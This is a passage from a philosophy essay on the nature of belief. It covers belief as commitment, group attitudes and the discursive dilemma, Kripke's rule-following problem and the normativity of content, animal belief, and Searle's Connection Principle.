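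In *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, Singh objects that these accounts describe the consequences of having a belief, not what a belief is. On Singh's view, Adam's beliefs commit him to the six days of creation because he is already committed, in a more basic sense, to the truth of the Bible. Likewise, Leila is answerable for her belief because of something about the belief itself, which Hieronymi does not identify.

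Singh proposes that to believe something is to represent it as true while binding that representation to a standard under which it is correct if and only if the thing is true. He regards this as an exercise of the will and compares it to Jacky's commitment to her partner, Joan. By committing herself, Jacky has given herself new reasons to treat Joan in certain ways, and Joan can complain if Jacky does not. Singh describes belief as a monogamous relationship with the truth, because no other standard, such as usefulness, can also decide whether the representation is correct.

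This does not mean people can believe whatever they like. Someone who bases an opinion on considerations she thinks irrelevant to its truth has not bound it to the truth. Wishful thinking is still possible, but it is a failure to live up to the commitment, much like neglecting a partner one is committed to.

Singh uses this account to distinguish belief from acceptance. L. Jonathan Cohen described acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise, and Michael Bratman added that people may, for practical reasons, accept a claim in one context and not in another. For example, a lawyer accepts in court that his client is innocent. If the client is guilty, the lawyer has not failed by any standard he set himself, whereas anyone who believed the client was innocent has made a mistake. On Singh's view, acceptance and belief differ in what makes them correct to adopt, as well as in how widely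 a person relies on them.

### Commitment without belief

Tebben (2018), in *Belief isn't voluntary, but commitment is*, separates belief from commitment, which Singh combines. According to Tebben, someone committed to a claim must reason as if it is true and may not reason as if it is false. People are usually committed to what they believe, but only commitment is voluntary.

Tebben uses this distinction to reply to William Alston, who argued that it makes no sense to say what people ought to believe, because they cannot control their beliefs. If Tebben is right, such statements can be about commitments, which people can control. Singh instead points out that nobody can sincerely assert something without thinking it true, yet we do not call sincere assertions involuntary. In his view, belief can be voluntary in the same way.

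The best example in favour of Tebben's view is a woman who says that her brother is dead, but that she is still grieving and doesn't really believe it yet. It usually sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", a puzzle that philosophers call Moore's paradox. Singh explains this by saying that when someone says whether she believes something, she expresses whether she is committed to its truth, so the speaker commits herself to the claim that it is raining and also declines to. On this explanation, the bereaved woman should sound absurd too, but she doesn't. Tebben can say that she has committed herself to the claim that her brother is dead but does not yet believe it.

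Singh could answer that the woman does believe it, since she is arranging the funeral, and that by "believe" she means something like feeling that it is real. Schwitzgebel might call hers an in-between case. The example shows that someone can commit herself to a claim before her feelings and habits fit it, but it doesn't clearly show that she can do so without believing the claim at all.

The distinction is more helpful with Juliet, the professor who defends racial equality and is surprised when a Black student makes a good point. Tebben allows that people can be committed to the falsity of their own beliefs when they know those beliefs have non-rational causes. Juliet might believe that some of her students are less intelligent yet be committed to denying it. This is a better description of her efforts to change than saying she holds two opposed beliefs, since she takes responsibility for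 only one of the opinions.

### Perceiving, forgetting and changing one's mind

Leila glances up and sees a heron on the railing of the bridge. She immediately believes that it is there, without deliberating or deciding anything. Hieronymi can easily say that Leila is answerable for this belief, since "it just seems that way" may be an adequate reason. Husserl can also account for the belief, because he thought that perception presents us with things before we do anything with them, and that noticing something leaves us with a lasting acquaintance with it.

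Singh has more difficulty, because his account requires Leila to have exercised her will. She could have distrusted her eyes, like the driver who realises that the water on the road is a mirage, but that does not show that she trusted them by an act of will. Singh admits that his account applies most plausibly to explicit beliefs that people have avowed, aloud or silently. He suggests extending it to implicit beliefs by treating them as commitments that a person could easily derive from explicit ones. The belief about the heron does not fit this either, since Leila did not derive it from anything.

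Tebben could say that Leila believes the heron is there but has not committed herself to that claim. But for Tebben, commitment is what forbids someone to reason as if a claim is false. Without that commitment, it seems Leila could believe there is a heron on the railing, conclude that the railing is empty, and break no rule. She would plainly be reasoning badly, so at least some norms of reasoning must apply to a belief whether or not anyone has chosen to be bound by them.

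Suppose that by October Leila has forgotten the bridge so completely that she has no opinion about it and would not recognise a photograph of it. She then no longer has a belief that could ground any of Shpall's commitments, or for which Hieronymi would call her answerable. Nor, in Husserl's terms, could she return to the conviction and find it hers. If she had forgotten only her reasons and kept her opinion, Hieronymi's account would still apply.

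Yet the council's minutes record what she said, and Owen has been driving his quad bike across the bridge all summer because of it. In Hamblin's system, the claim would still be in her commitment store. Tebben notes that people cannot purposely fulfil a requirement they are unaware of, though he finds it somewhat plausible to hold them to it if their ignorance is their own fault. So it may be unfair to blame Leila for not rechecking the bridge before anyone reminds her. But once Owen shows her the minutes, she must defend or withdraw the claim, and she cannot reply that forgetting it ended her responsibility.

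Suppose instead that Leila had not forgotten, but had read in June that bridges of this design rot from the inside. She stops believing that the bridge is sound and tells nobody. Her belief no longer commits her to anything, because she can change her mind without announcing it, but her statement still commits her until she withdraws it. It is rational for her to walk the long way round, but she is letting Owen down by not telling him.

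People can also withdraw a statement without changing their minds. In 1633, the Inquisition made Galileo renounce the claim that the earth moves. He presumably still believed it. After the retraction he was no longer publicly committed to the claim, but he was still just as answerable to the evidence about the earth's motion.

These cases suggest that a belief and a statement bind people in different ways. Leila's belief makes her answerable for whether the bridge is sound, but only as long as she holds that belief. Her statement makes her responsible to the people who rely on it until she takes it back. Tebben is therefore right to distinguish commitment from belief, but wrong if he means that we choose every commitment in our thinking.

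### A court that disagrees with its judges

Groups also commit themselves through statements and decisions. These commitments can outlast the members who made them, as when a court follows a precedent set by judges who have since died.

Suppose Owen's quad bike falls through the footbridge and he sues the parish council. By law, the council must pay him if and only if it had a duty to maintain the bridge and neglected that duty. Three judges vote in March on whether the council had the duty and in June on whether it neglected the bridge. They leave the question of payment until September.

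| | Did the council have a duty? | Did it neglect the bridge? | Must it pay Owen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Bose | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. Bose thinks the council looked after the bridge properly, and Cole thinks looking after it was not the council's job, so both conclude that the council owes Owen nothing. But by September the court has ruled that the council had a duty and that it neglected the bridge. All three judges accept that, under the law, these two rulings together require the council to pay. The court's past votes therefore commit it to making the council pay, although two of its three judges think the council owes nothing.

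If the court simply votes again in September, it will contradict itself. It could avoid this by reversing the ruling on duty or the one on neglect, just as Beth could have given up one of her beliefs about the murderer. But two of the three judges agree with each ruling. The court can be consistent only by taking a view that most of its members reject.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discovered this problem in court decisions. It can affect any group that has to decide connected questions, such as a political party that votes on taxes in the spring and on spending in the autumn. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this general version the discursive dilemma.

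In 2002, Christian List and Pettit proved that better voting rules cannot remove the problem entirely. No procedure can guarantee that a group's views will be both consistent and complete if the procedure must work whatever consistent opinions the members hold, count all members equally, and decide every question in the same way, from the members' opinions on that question alone. For example, a court that adopted a view only when its judges were unanimous would never contradict itself, but in Owen's case it would have no view on duty, neglect or payment.

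A group that needs definite and consistent views must therefore give up one of these conditions. Many groups let their answers to some questions settle the others, as our court does if its rulings on duty and neglect decide whether the council must pay. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that such a group has attitudes of its own, which are not just a summary of its members' views on each question.

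To see why, imagine another court in which Adler's opinions are the same, but both other judges think that the council neglected the bridge and had no duty to maintain it. The judges again vote two to one against payment. But this court has also rejected the claim that the council had a duty, so it awards Owen nothing. The two courts therefore reach opposite verdicts even though their judges are divided in the same way over payment.

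List and Pettit accept that the judges' opinions on all the questions, together with the procedure, still determine the verdict. They think the court's attitudes depend on its members as a person's attitudes depend on her brain, but that treating the court as a single agent is still the best way to understand what it does. For example, Owen's lawyer can predict the result in September from the court's earlier rulings, without knowing how any of the judges voted.

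On most views, a court has no consciousness of its own (although Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious). So if List and Pettit are right, something can have attitudes without being a conscious subject. But a court works only through conscious judges, so it does not show that attitudes could exist in a world without consciousness. It is also not an example of Fodor and Lepore's "intentional zombie", except perhaps if we consider the court apart from its judges.

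### Whether groups believe or only accept

On the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, a group believes something if its members are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". They create this commitment by openly expressing their readiness to share in it. They then have to speak and act together, as far as they can, like a single person who believed the claim, though none of them has to believe it personally.

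In one of Gilbert's examples, a group meets to discuss poetry and agrees on how to read a poem. A member who later contradicts this reading, without saying that she is speaking only for herself, gives the others grounds for complaint. She also cannot cancel the group's commitment on her own, whereas Leila could revoke her conviction about the bridge without asking anyone.

Gilbert's account explains why Judge Cole should not announce on the court's behalf that the council owes nothing, even though he believes it. In a discursive dilemma, what the judges agreed to earlier may also commit them to a conclusion that most of them never favoured.

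K. Brad Wray objects that Gilbert describes acceptance, not belief, because groups adopt their views to further their goals. A committee can adopt a position this way by a show of hands, but people cannot decide what to believe this way. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is dangerous but agree that the company will maintain that it is safe. They are jointly committed to speaking like a single person who believes smoking is safe. Gilbert's account seems to imply that the company does believe this, and so is not lying when it tells its customers that smoking is safe, even though it clearly is lying.

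A court is also more like the lawyer who accepts that his client is innocent than like someone who believes it. It may have to disregard evidence that the police obtained illegally, even if everyone in the room finds it convincing. A person who wanted to know the truth could not set that evidence aside just because the police had no warrant. The court's ruling also holds only for legal purposes. It settles whether the council must pay Owen, but a historian of the village would be free to reach a different conclusion.

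The objection is weaker against groups whose purpose is to find something out. Suppose a panel of doctors votes that a drug works, recommends it, and withdraws the recommendation when a larger trial fails. Voting is voluntary, but each doctor votes for what she thinks the evidence shows, and the panel relies on the result in everything it does. A traditional dispositionalist has little reason to deny that the panel believed the drug worked. Schwitzgebel's liberal version is more demanding because it also counts dispositions to have feelings such as surprise, and the panel as a whole presumably felt no surprise when the trial failed.

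The same approach gives the right result for the tobacco company. If it sets money aside for lawsuits from sick smokers and pays its chemists to look for a less harmful cigarette, it is acting on the view that smoking is dangerous, whatever its directors have agreed to say.

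## Do attributions of belief rest on norms?

Leila's belief about the footbridge made her answerable for whether it was sound. Some philosophers, most famously Brandom, think every belief makes the believer answerable in this way, because saying that someone believes something already places her under norms. This view would help explain how a belief can bind someone who is not thinking about it.

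Suppose Mina believes that the last bus leaves at eleven. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Mina's belief has a content, so it can be correct or incorrect. It is correct if the last bus leaves at eleven and incorrect if it leaves at half past ten.
2. Correctness is a normative matter. If the bus leaves at half past ten, Mina does not believe what she ought to believe.
3. Norms do not reduce to what someone is disposed to do. Mina is disposed to reach the stop at ten to eleven, but that does not make it the right time to arrive.
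4. To attribute the belief to Mina is therefore to place her under norms. For example, she ought to give it up if she reads the new timetable.
5. Someone can be under a norm without being aware of it, like a driver who has missed the sign for a speed limit.

If all this is right, Mina is subject to the norms that come with her belief even while she is asleep. Few philosophers deny that beliefs can be correct or incorrect. They disagree about whether this implies anything about what people ought to believe, and about whether dispositions could determine which beliefs are correct.

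### The grip of concepts

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom traces the argument to Kant, Frege and Wittgenstein. Descartes had asked how well we grasp our concepts, and in particular whether our ideas are clear and distinct. Kant, as Brandom reads him, asked how concepts bind us. Someone who calls an animal a whale has to accept that it is a mammal and not a fish, however little zoology she knows. Kant thought of concepts as rules and held that people are responsible for their judgements in a way that they are not responsible for their reflexes. A parrot can learn to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red, and iron reliably rusts in damp air, but neither is obliged to give reasons for its response.

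Frege insisted on separating the causes of a thought from its truth. Superstitions have psychological causes just as sound conclusions do, so a psychologist could know everything that led Mina to her belief about when the bus leaves without knowing whether it is true. Brandom took from Wittgenstein the idea that not every norm can be a rule that people consult.

### Plus and quus

Wittgenstein also inspired the most famous argument against explaining meaning by dispositions, which the philosopher Saul Kripke published in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose Nora adds up bills in a small café and has never dealt with a number as large as 57. One evening, two parties who owe £68 and £57 decide to pay together, and Nora writes down £125.

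A sceptic tells her that she should have written £5. He suggests that whenever she used the word "plus" in the past, she meant a different function, quus. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines it in this way:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Nora has ever done fits both functions. If she wants to keep using "plus" as before, what makes £125 the right answer?

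Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about Nora should make it false, and that fact is hard to find. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind and behaviour, so her problem is not a lack of evidence. She might say that she was following a general instruction to count out one pile of coins, count out another, push them together and count them all. But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the original piles has 57 coins or more. A special feeling whenever she meant plus would not help either, since the same feeling could accompany quus.

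The argument applies to beliefs as well as words. If nothing makes it the case that Nora has the concept of addition, nothing makes it the case that she believes 68 plus 57 is 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes Paul Boghossian as observing that the argument would work against anything with content. Representationalists therefore cannot answer it by saying that Nora's mind has stored a plus sign, because something would still have to make that sign mean plus.

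### What dispositions can settle

The obvious reply is that Nora means plus because she is disposed to give the sum. If someone had asked her last week what 68 plus 57 is, she would have said 125.

But Nora has no disposition to give an answer for some numbers, because they are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and then nothing Nora is disposed to say distinguishes the two. Simon Blackburn replied that an ordinary glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, Nora's answer for enormous numbers is the one she would reach by repeating her usual steps enough times. Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be an ordinary glass, whereas Nora might need a brain the size of the universe. She would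 also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this hardly means she has the potential to become world champion.

Blackburn's appeal to Nora's usual steps still looks promising, but it faces two objections. To add in columns, Nora needs to know only the hundred sums of two single digits and how to carry, and these few dispositions extend to sums she will never attempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, and rule-following is what the dispositionalist was trying to explain. Everything Nora has done also fits a different procedure, whose steps change once a sum has more columns than she will ever write.

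Mistakes cause another difficulty. Nora's colleague Hugo always forgets to carry, so he thinks that 19 plus 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", he means a function for which 28 is the correct answer, and he has not made a mistake. Jared Warren proposes that we count only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and not drunk or exhausted. This excludes some errors, but not Hugo's, because he forgets to carry even when he is clear-headed. It also doesn't show that Nora's clear-headed answers are correct. If she meant quus, her clear-headed answer of 125 would be wrong, and it is hard to rule this out without assuming that she means plus.

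Henry Jackman thinks the sceptic reaches this point only by considering one disposition at a time. That seems a good point about Hugo, who would presumably take back his answer if he counted out two piles of 19 coins and found 38 in all. His dispositions as a whole fit addition better than they fit the function for which 28 is correct.

They do not rule out a version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers too large for anyone to add. David Lewis answered that adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, whereas following quus means doing something different, and that this makes addition more eligible to be what we mean. He relied on a distinction between more and less natural properties, which he also needed for his theory of scientific laws. Boghossian doubts that the naturalness of a property like electric charge has anything to do with mathematical functions. James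 Shaw has therefore defended a version of Lewis's answer that uses only everyday notions of regularity.

Some critics add that Nora knows what she means without comparing hypotheses to see which is simplest. That is true, but regularity could determine what she means without her consulting it. By appealing to regularity, dispositionalists can give a reasonable answer to the question of which function she means.

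Kripke also objected that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive". Even a perfect prediction of what Nora will write on the bill leaves out what she should write. But this objection works only if correctness is a matter of what people should do, so the case against dispositions depends partly on the second step of the argument. The objection also applies mainly to philosophers who want to explain content without mentioning minds. Schwitzgebel is not attempting this, and can say that part of believing that 68 plus 57 is 125 is being ready to conclude that £120 will not cover the bill.

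Kripke's own proposal, which he found in Wittgenstein, was to stop looking for a fact about Nora alone. We say that she means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough, which helps us decide whether to trust her with the bills. But the rest of us have also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask what makes it true that we don't all mean quus. Wright (1984) accepts that a community can support a thin notion of correct usage, but he thinks a community is no better a source of objective meaning than one person alone.

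### Rules for following rules

When Nora explained "plus" by an instruction about counting, the sceptic asked what she meant by "count". Whatever rule she gives next, he can ask about the words in that one. Wittgenstein remarked that a signpost alone does not determine whether to go the way the finger points or the opposite way. The council could put up a second sign explaining how to read the first, but walkers would have to know how to read that one too.

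Lewis Carroll described a similar regress about inference in 1895. Suppose that before Nadia could conclude that the library was shut, she had to accept a third premise, that if her two beliefs about the holiday and the library are true, then the library is shut. She would then need a fourth premise to connect those three with the conclusion, and so on, so she would never reach the conclusion and go home.

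John McDowell concludes that the sceptic wrongly assumes that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before anything can accord with it. Brandom concludes that stated rules depend on norms already implicit in what people do. For example, children learn to object to "two sheeps" before they can state a rule about plurals.

The regress supports the claim that people can be under norms they are not aware of. If Nadia had to consult a statement of every norm that applied to her, she would need another norm for consulting it, and so on, and no norm could ever bind her. But the regress also makes it harder to say how following an unstated rule differs from merely behaving as if one were following it. Wright later concluded that rules do not guide us at all in the most basic uses of language.

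### Whether correctness prescribes anything

Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Against Content Normativity*, accept that every content has conditions under which it is correct, but they call this fact "normatively innocent". Calling Mina's belief incorrect may only classify it as false. A lottery draw likewise divides tickets into winners and losers, but nobody with a losing ticket has broken a rule. We need another premise to get from "Mina's belief is false" to "Mina ought not to have it".

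Such premises are easy to find, but they seem to come from elsewhere. For example, Mina ought to find out when the bus leaves because she wants to get home. *Making It Explicit* offers truth as one standard for assertions, but MacFarlane (2009) points out in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* that truth might be purely descriptive, and that we might attach the norm to it from outside. Anandi Hattiangadi makes a similar objection about language. As *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions* summarises it, the only plausible "oughts" that follow from the meanings of words depend on a speaker's wish to tell the truth or to communicate.

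Defenders of the norm reply that calling something correct does more than describe it. Gideon Rosen gives the example of a pianist playing the *Moonlight Sonata*. Playing certain notes makes the performance correct, but calling it correct also says that those notes are the ones that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) allows this as an account of the ordinary notion of correctness, but adds that it only leaves room to argue that correctness in meaning is normative.

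It is also hard to say what the norm would be. If people ought to believe something if and only if it is true, Mina ought to believe every truth there is, including the number of coins in the driver's pocket. A norm that she ought to believe something *only if* it is true would not forbid false beliefs. If the bus doesn't leave at eleven, she has no duty to believe that it does, but she could believe it without breaking the rule. Daniel Whiting proposes that people *may* believe something if and only if it is true. This forbids Mina's false belief without requiring her to find out about the coins, although critics say it is too weak to explain why people should also follow their evidence.

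None of these versions would help Mina much. To follow a norm of believing only what is true, she would have to rely on her own opinion about when the bus leaves, so she would keep whatever opinion she had. A norm about evidence is more helpful. Until she sees the new timetable, she has a false belief but has not reasoned badly. Once she has read it, she has no excuse for keeping that belief.

This suggests a better way to argue that attributing a belief places someone under norms. If Mina only hoped that the last bus leaves at eleven, she could read the timetable and go on hoping without making a mistake, though her hope would have the same content as her belief. So the norm seems to come from believing rather than from content, and a defender of the argument can accept most of what Glüer and Wikforss say about content.

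Suppose Mina always cycles and has no interest in buses. If she stood reading a timetable that showed the last bus as leaving at half past ten, and still believed that it left at eleven, we would think something had gone wrong in her reasoning, even though none of her plans depended on it. This counts against the view that truth matters to believers only because it is useful to them, or for some moral reason. Mina falls short of a real standard, but it is less clear that the standard is an obligation. When we say her reasoning went wrong, we might mean only that her mind was not working as it should.

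Glüer and Wikforss argue separately against the stronger view that norms give beliefs their content. If a norm does this by guiding people, they must already have some state with its own content, such as accepting the norm. A further norm would have to give that state its content, and so on without end. If the norm doesn't have to guide anyone, the regress stops, but the norm seems to do nothing. *Rules Regresses* argues that this dilemma is slightly too simple, since a norm might, for instance, guide people on some occasions and merely apply to them on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that every guided belief would then still depend on an unguided one, and suggests that the view may survive only if norms can apply regardless of what anyone thinks of them. This fits the idea that norms bind people who are unaware of them, but leaves open where such norms could come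 from.

### Rationality and biological function

Dennett and Davidson found a standard in the way we interpret one another. Dennett's method is to attribute to Mina the beliefs she ought to have, given what she has seen and what she needs to know. Davidson thought we cannot understand people unless we take them to be largely consistent and largely right about the world. As MacFarlane explains, Davidson treated truth as an undefined concept that we grasp through its role in a wider theory, which we test by whether it makes sense of people as rational agents.

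This norm differs from an ordinary rule, which someone can break as often as she likes. If Mina kept saying that the bus had left while running to catch it, and most of her behaviour was like this, we would eventually stop attributing beliefs to her rather than accuse her of having thousands of bad ones. Some degree of rationality therefore looks more like a condition for having beliefs than a rule for those who have them. It can be both up to a point, because we can pick out an occasional lapse and hold Mina to a better standard when most of what she says and does makes sense.

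The philosopher Ruth Millikan explained such norms by biological function. A heart is supposed to pump blood, even if disease prevents it, because animals still have hearts as a result of what pumping blood did for their ancestors. A function needn't be usually fulfilled. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one is still their function. In her view, the mechanisms that produce beliefs also have functions, and a false belief is one that fails to match the world in the way that has made such beliefs useful.

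In 1990 she applied this to Kripke's problem. When a male hoverfly sees a female pass, he sets off to intercept her, turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. We can invent a rule like quus for him, on which he turns in the usual way unless her image crosses at one particular speed, in which case he stays where he is. If no female ever passed his ancestors at that speed, their behaviour fits both rules. But only the simple rule explains how they caught mates, since the exception never had any effect. The fly is therefore supposed to follow the simple rule, although he is unaware of it and nobody laid it down.

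This is the clearest example of a standard that applies to a creature unaware of it. Millikan's account also explains mistakes well, because a fly that turns the wrong way has failed by the standard its ancestors' success set. But choosing the simple rule relies on something like Lewis's preference for regularity, and biology may not determine precisely what a creature's brain represents. A frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly, and philosophers have argued at length over whether its brain represents flies, food or small dark moving things. Like Dretske's account, Millikan's implies that a newly assembled duplicate of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, would have no beliefs.

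Functions can explain why something counts as a mistake, but not the responsibility that interested Kant. A failing heart isn't performing its function, but nobody can ask it to justify itself. Benjamin Jarvis compares beliefs to maps, which ought to show the land correctly although they have no duty to do so. If that is the only "ought" that comes with every belief, attributing a belief to Mina implies that she can get things wrong, but doesn't yet imply that she owes anyone an explanation.

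### Who makes the norms

Brandom wanted norms of the second sort, and he thought people institute them by how they treat one another. He imagines a community in which nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a particular tree. The members have never stated this rule, but they beat anyone who goes in without a leaf. A more sophisticated community might instead forbid the offender to attend the weekly festival, so that breaking one norm changes what the offender may do under other norms.

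In conversation, speakers incur a penalty for being committed to something they are not entitled to. MacFarlane observes that how they got into this position makes no difference. Ines incurs the same penalty whether she says outright that there is meat in the soup or says only that there is pancetta in it. So the people keeping score can hold her to a commitment she has never noticed, if they notice it themselves.

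Philosophers distinguish between original and derived intentionality. The word "eggs" on a shopping list refers to eggs only because the shopper uses it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought about eggs does not seem to get its content from anyone else, so its intentionality would be original. Brandom holds that only language users have the original kind, and that they have it as members of a community who keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements. On his view, animals can have beliefs only derivatively, because we treat them as having reasons for what they do.

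This seems circular. When Karl attributes a commitment to Ines, he takes her to have committed herself to something, and this is itself an attitude with a content. If his attitude has that content because Ines attributes commitments to him, then each person's attitudes depend on the other's for their content, which leaves unexplained how either person's attitudes have any content at all.

Brandom could reply that attributing begins as something people do, so the villagers with sticks do not need to think "he has broken the rule about leaves". But their blows then fit too many rules, as Nora's sums did. They might be punishing anyone who enters without a leaf, or only those who do so before some date that has not yet arrived. We can exclude the second rule by saying that the villagers strike when it is correct to strike, but then we have explained one norm by another. Brandom accepts this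 and says it is "norms all the way down". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosen and Hattiangadi object that he may then have nothing informative to say about how people institute the most basic norms. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* rates the chapter in which he discusses this as one of the least satisfactory in his book.

Verheggen, following Davidson, accepts the circle and gives up on explaining content in terms that don't presuppose it. She argues that a person can have thoughts only if they are aware that they might be mistaken, and that this awareness requires having talked to someone else about a world they share. These would be substantial claims about what thinking requires, even if we cannot state them without using the notion of thought.

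Dennett avoided the circle differently, by identifying beliefs with patterns that exist whether or not anybody interprets them. He also denied that our own intentionality is original in any deep sense. His example was a drinks machine built to accept American quarters, which also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake by accepting the Panamanian coin. If somebody moves the machine to Panama to collect those coins, the same internal state becomes a correct response. Dennett thought that human thoughts likewise owe their content to what evolution selected us to do, except that natural selection, unlike the machine's designers, had no intentions.

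The charge of circularity seems to defeat the idea that all intentionality rests on attributions. Mina had her belief about the bus before anyone wondered what she believed. But the charge doesn't affect the weaker claim that whoever attributes the belief to her judges her by certain standards. Karl can apply the rules of arithmetic to Nora's bill without having created either the rules or her belief about the total.

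### Animals without language

Davidson went further than Brandom and denied that animals without language have beliefs. He discussed an example of Norman Malcolm's in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought we should obviously say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, or in the tree the cat went up last time. He thought that if we cannot say, we have no good reason to attribute any particular one of these beliefs.

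Davidson's main argument was that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. To believe something, he held, a creature must be capable of surprise, that is, of realising that what it believed was false. It must therefore grasp the difference between what it believes and what is so, and he thought that only creatures who talk to one another could come to grasp this.

The question about the oak does not show that the dog has no belief. We could not say exactly what Sydney believed about the beer in her fridge either, and nobody concludes that she had no belief about it. The dog's concepts are presumably coarser than ours, so our sentences describe its beliefs only roughly.

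Davidson's main argument confuses being wrong with knowing that one could be wrong. Most children under four have trouble explaining that someone else has a false belief, but a three-year-old who looks for her shoes in the wrong cupboard has surely made a mistake about where they are. She can find the cupboard empty and look somewhere else without thinking about her earlier belief.

Some animals also do more than react to what is in front of them. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and wax worms, which jays prefer. Four hours later the birds searched mainly where they had hidden the worms. After 124 hours, birds that had learned that worms go bad searched for the peanuts instead. The experimenters had removed the food before these tests, so the jays could not have been smelling it. They seem to have combined their memory of what they had hidden, where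 and how long ago, with what they had learned about worms.

A jay in the wild goes hungry if it is wrong about where its food is, whether or not anyone is watching. It is therefore hard to see how the bird's information could get its content from us, as a shopping list gets its content from the shopper. On Millikan's account, the bird's state can be mistaken in its own right, and on Dennett's, it fits a pattern of belief and desire.

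Brandom can still say that the jay has no commitments, because it cannot give a reason for digging by the fence or take anything back when it finds nothing there. Ines can do both, but this difference is a better reason to deny that every belief involves a commitment of Brandom's kind than to deny that jays have beliefs.

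## Must a believer be conscious?

A scrub jay cannot give a reason for digging by the fence, but most people would assume that it feels hungry and sees the fence. Some philosophers think that only a creature with phenomenal consciousness can believe anything. A creature is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, which are states that it feels like something to be in.

The idea that belief requires consciousness could mean any of the following:

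- Every belief is conscious for as long as someone holds it.
- Every belief could become conscious.
- Every believer is a conscious subject, meaning a being that can have experiences.

Each claim implies the ones below it, but not the ones above. Jones keeps his opinions while he sleeps, so not every belief is conscious, unless standing beliefs are not really beliefs. His case is consistent with the other claims, because he could call his opinions to mind if somebody woke him. A counterexample to the claim that every belief could become conscious would be a belief that its owner could never bring to mind, and a counterexample to the claim that every believer is a conscious subject would be a believer with no experiences at all. A panel of doctors that relies on a drug might be such a believer, but it works only through conscious doctors.

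### Searle's Connection Principle

The best-known argument that beliefs must be able to become conscious comes from Searle's *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), and he returned to it in a 1992 book. His conclusion, which he called the Connection Principle, covers every state that is about something, not only beliefs. Searle objected to explaining speech and vision by mental rules that nobody could become aware of. He wanted psychologists to replace these rules with brain mechanisms, just as biologists stopped saying that plants turn towards the sun because they want light, and now say that a mechanism turns them and that the turning helps them survive.

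Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, fills some gaps in the reasoning. With his additions, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some things really are about something, and others only behave as if they were. People say that a lawn is thirsty, but a lawn does not want anything.
2. A state that really is about something presents it under an aspect. Water is H₂O, but a child can believe that there is water in a glass without believing that there is H₂O in it.
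3. Facts about behaviour, neurons or anything else that an outside observer could record do not constitute the aspect.
4. While a belief is unconscious, there is nothing there except neurons and what they are doing.
5. The belief has an aspect even then, so it must get the aspect from its relation to something else. The only candidate is a conscious thought.
6. An unconscious belief is therefore a feature of the brain that can cause a conscious thought with that aspect.

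Most philosophers accept that beliefs have aspects, but many reject the claim that third-person facts cannot constitute them. Fodor could say that the child's mind stores a sentence containing a symbol for water and no sentence containing symbols for hydrogen and oxygen. Searle would ask what makes the symbol mean water, much as Kripke's sceptic asked what makes "plus" mean plus. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* answers with Millikan's theory of biological functions, which does not mention consciousness. But functions may be too coarse to distinguish a belief about water from a belief about H₂O, because our ancestors survived by drinking water, and drinking H₂O would have helped them in exactly the same way.

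In *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, Schröder (2010) suspects that Searle has confused what exists with what we can know. An observer might be unable to tell from a child's behaviour whether she thinks of a liquid as water, even though something in her brain determines whether she does. *Consciousness and the first person* traces Searle's argument to the assumption that only conscious states can have a point of view of their own, and rejects that assumption.

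Ludwig objects to the move from neurons to conscious thought. Searle needs to say that the neurons are not enough by themselves to give an unconscious belief its aspect. If he means that a description of the neurons would not logically imply the aspect, the neurons could still cause the belief to have it, and nothing else would be needed. He might instead mean that neurons cannot cause a state to have an aspect. If this applies to all neurons, they cannot produce conscious thoughts with aspects either, and Searle firmly believes that they do. If it applies only to neurons whose activity is unconscious, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

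Ludwig's dilemma seems to defeat Searle's argument for the Connection Principle, but Ludwig still accepts the principle. He thinks a better argument for it would start by asking what makes an unconscious mental state belong to one person and not another.

Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle says consciousness gives beliefs their aspects only because he can think of nothing else that could, and that he hasn't explained why relative humidity or the time of day couldn't do so. That is a little unfair, since conscious thoughts plainly have aspects and humidity does not. But we would still need to know how a thought that someone never has could give her belief an aspect.

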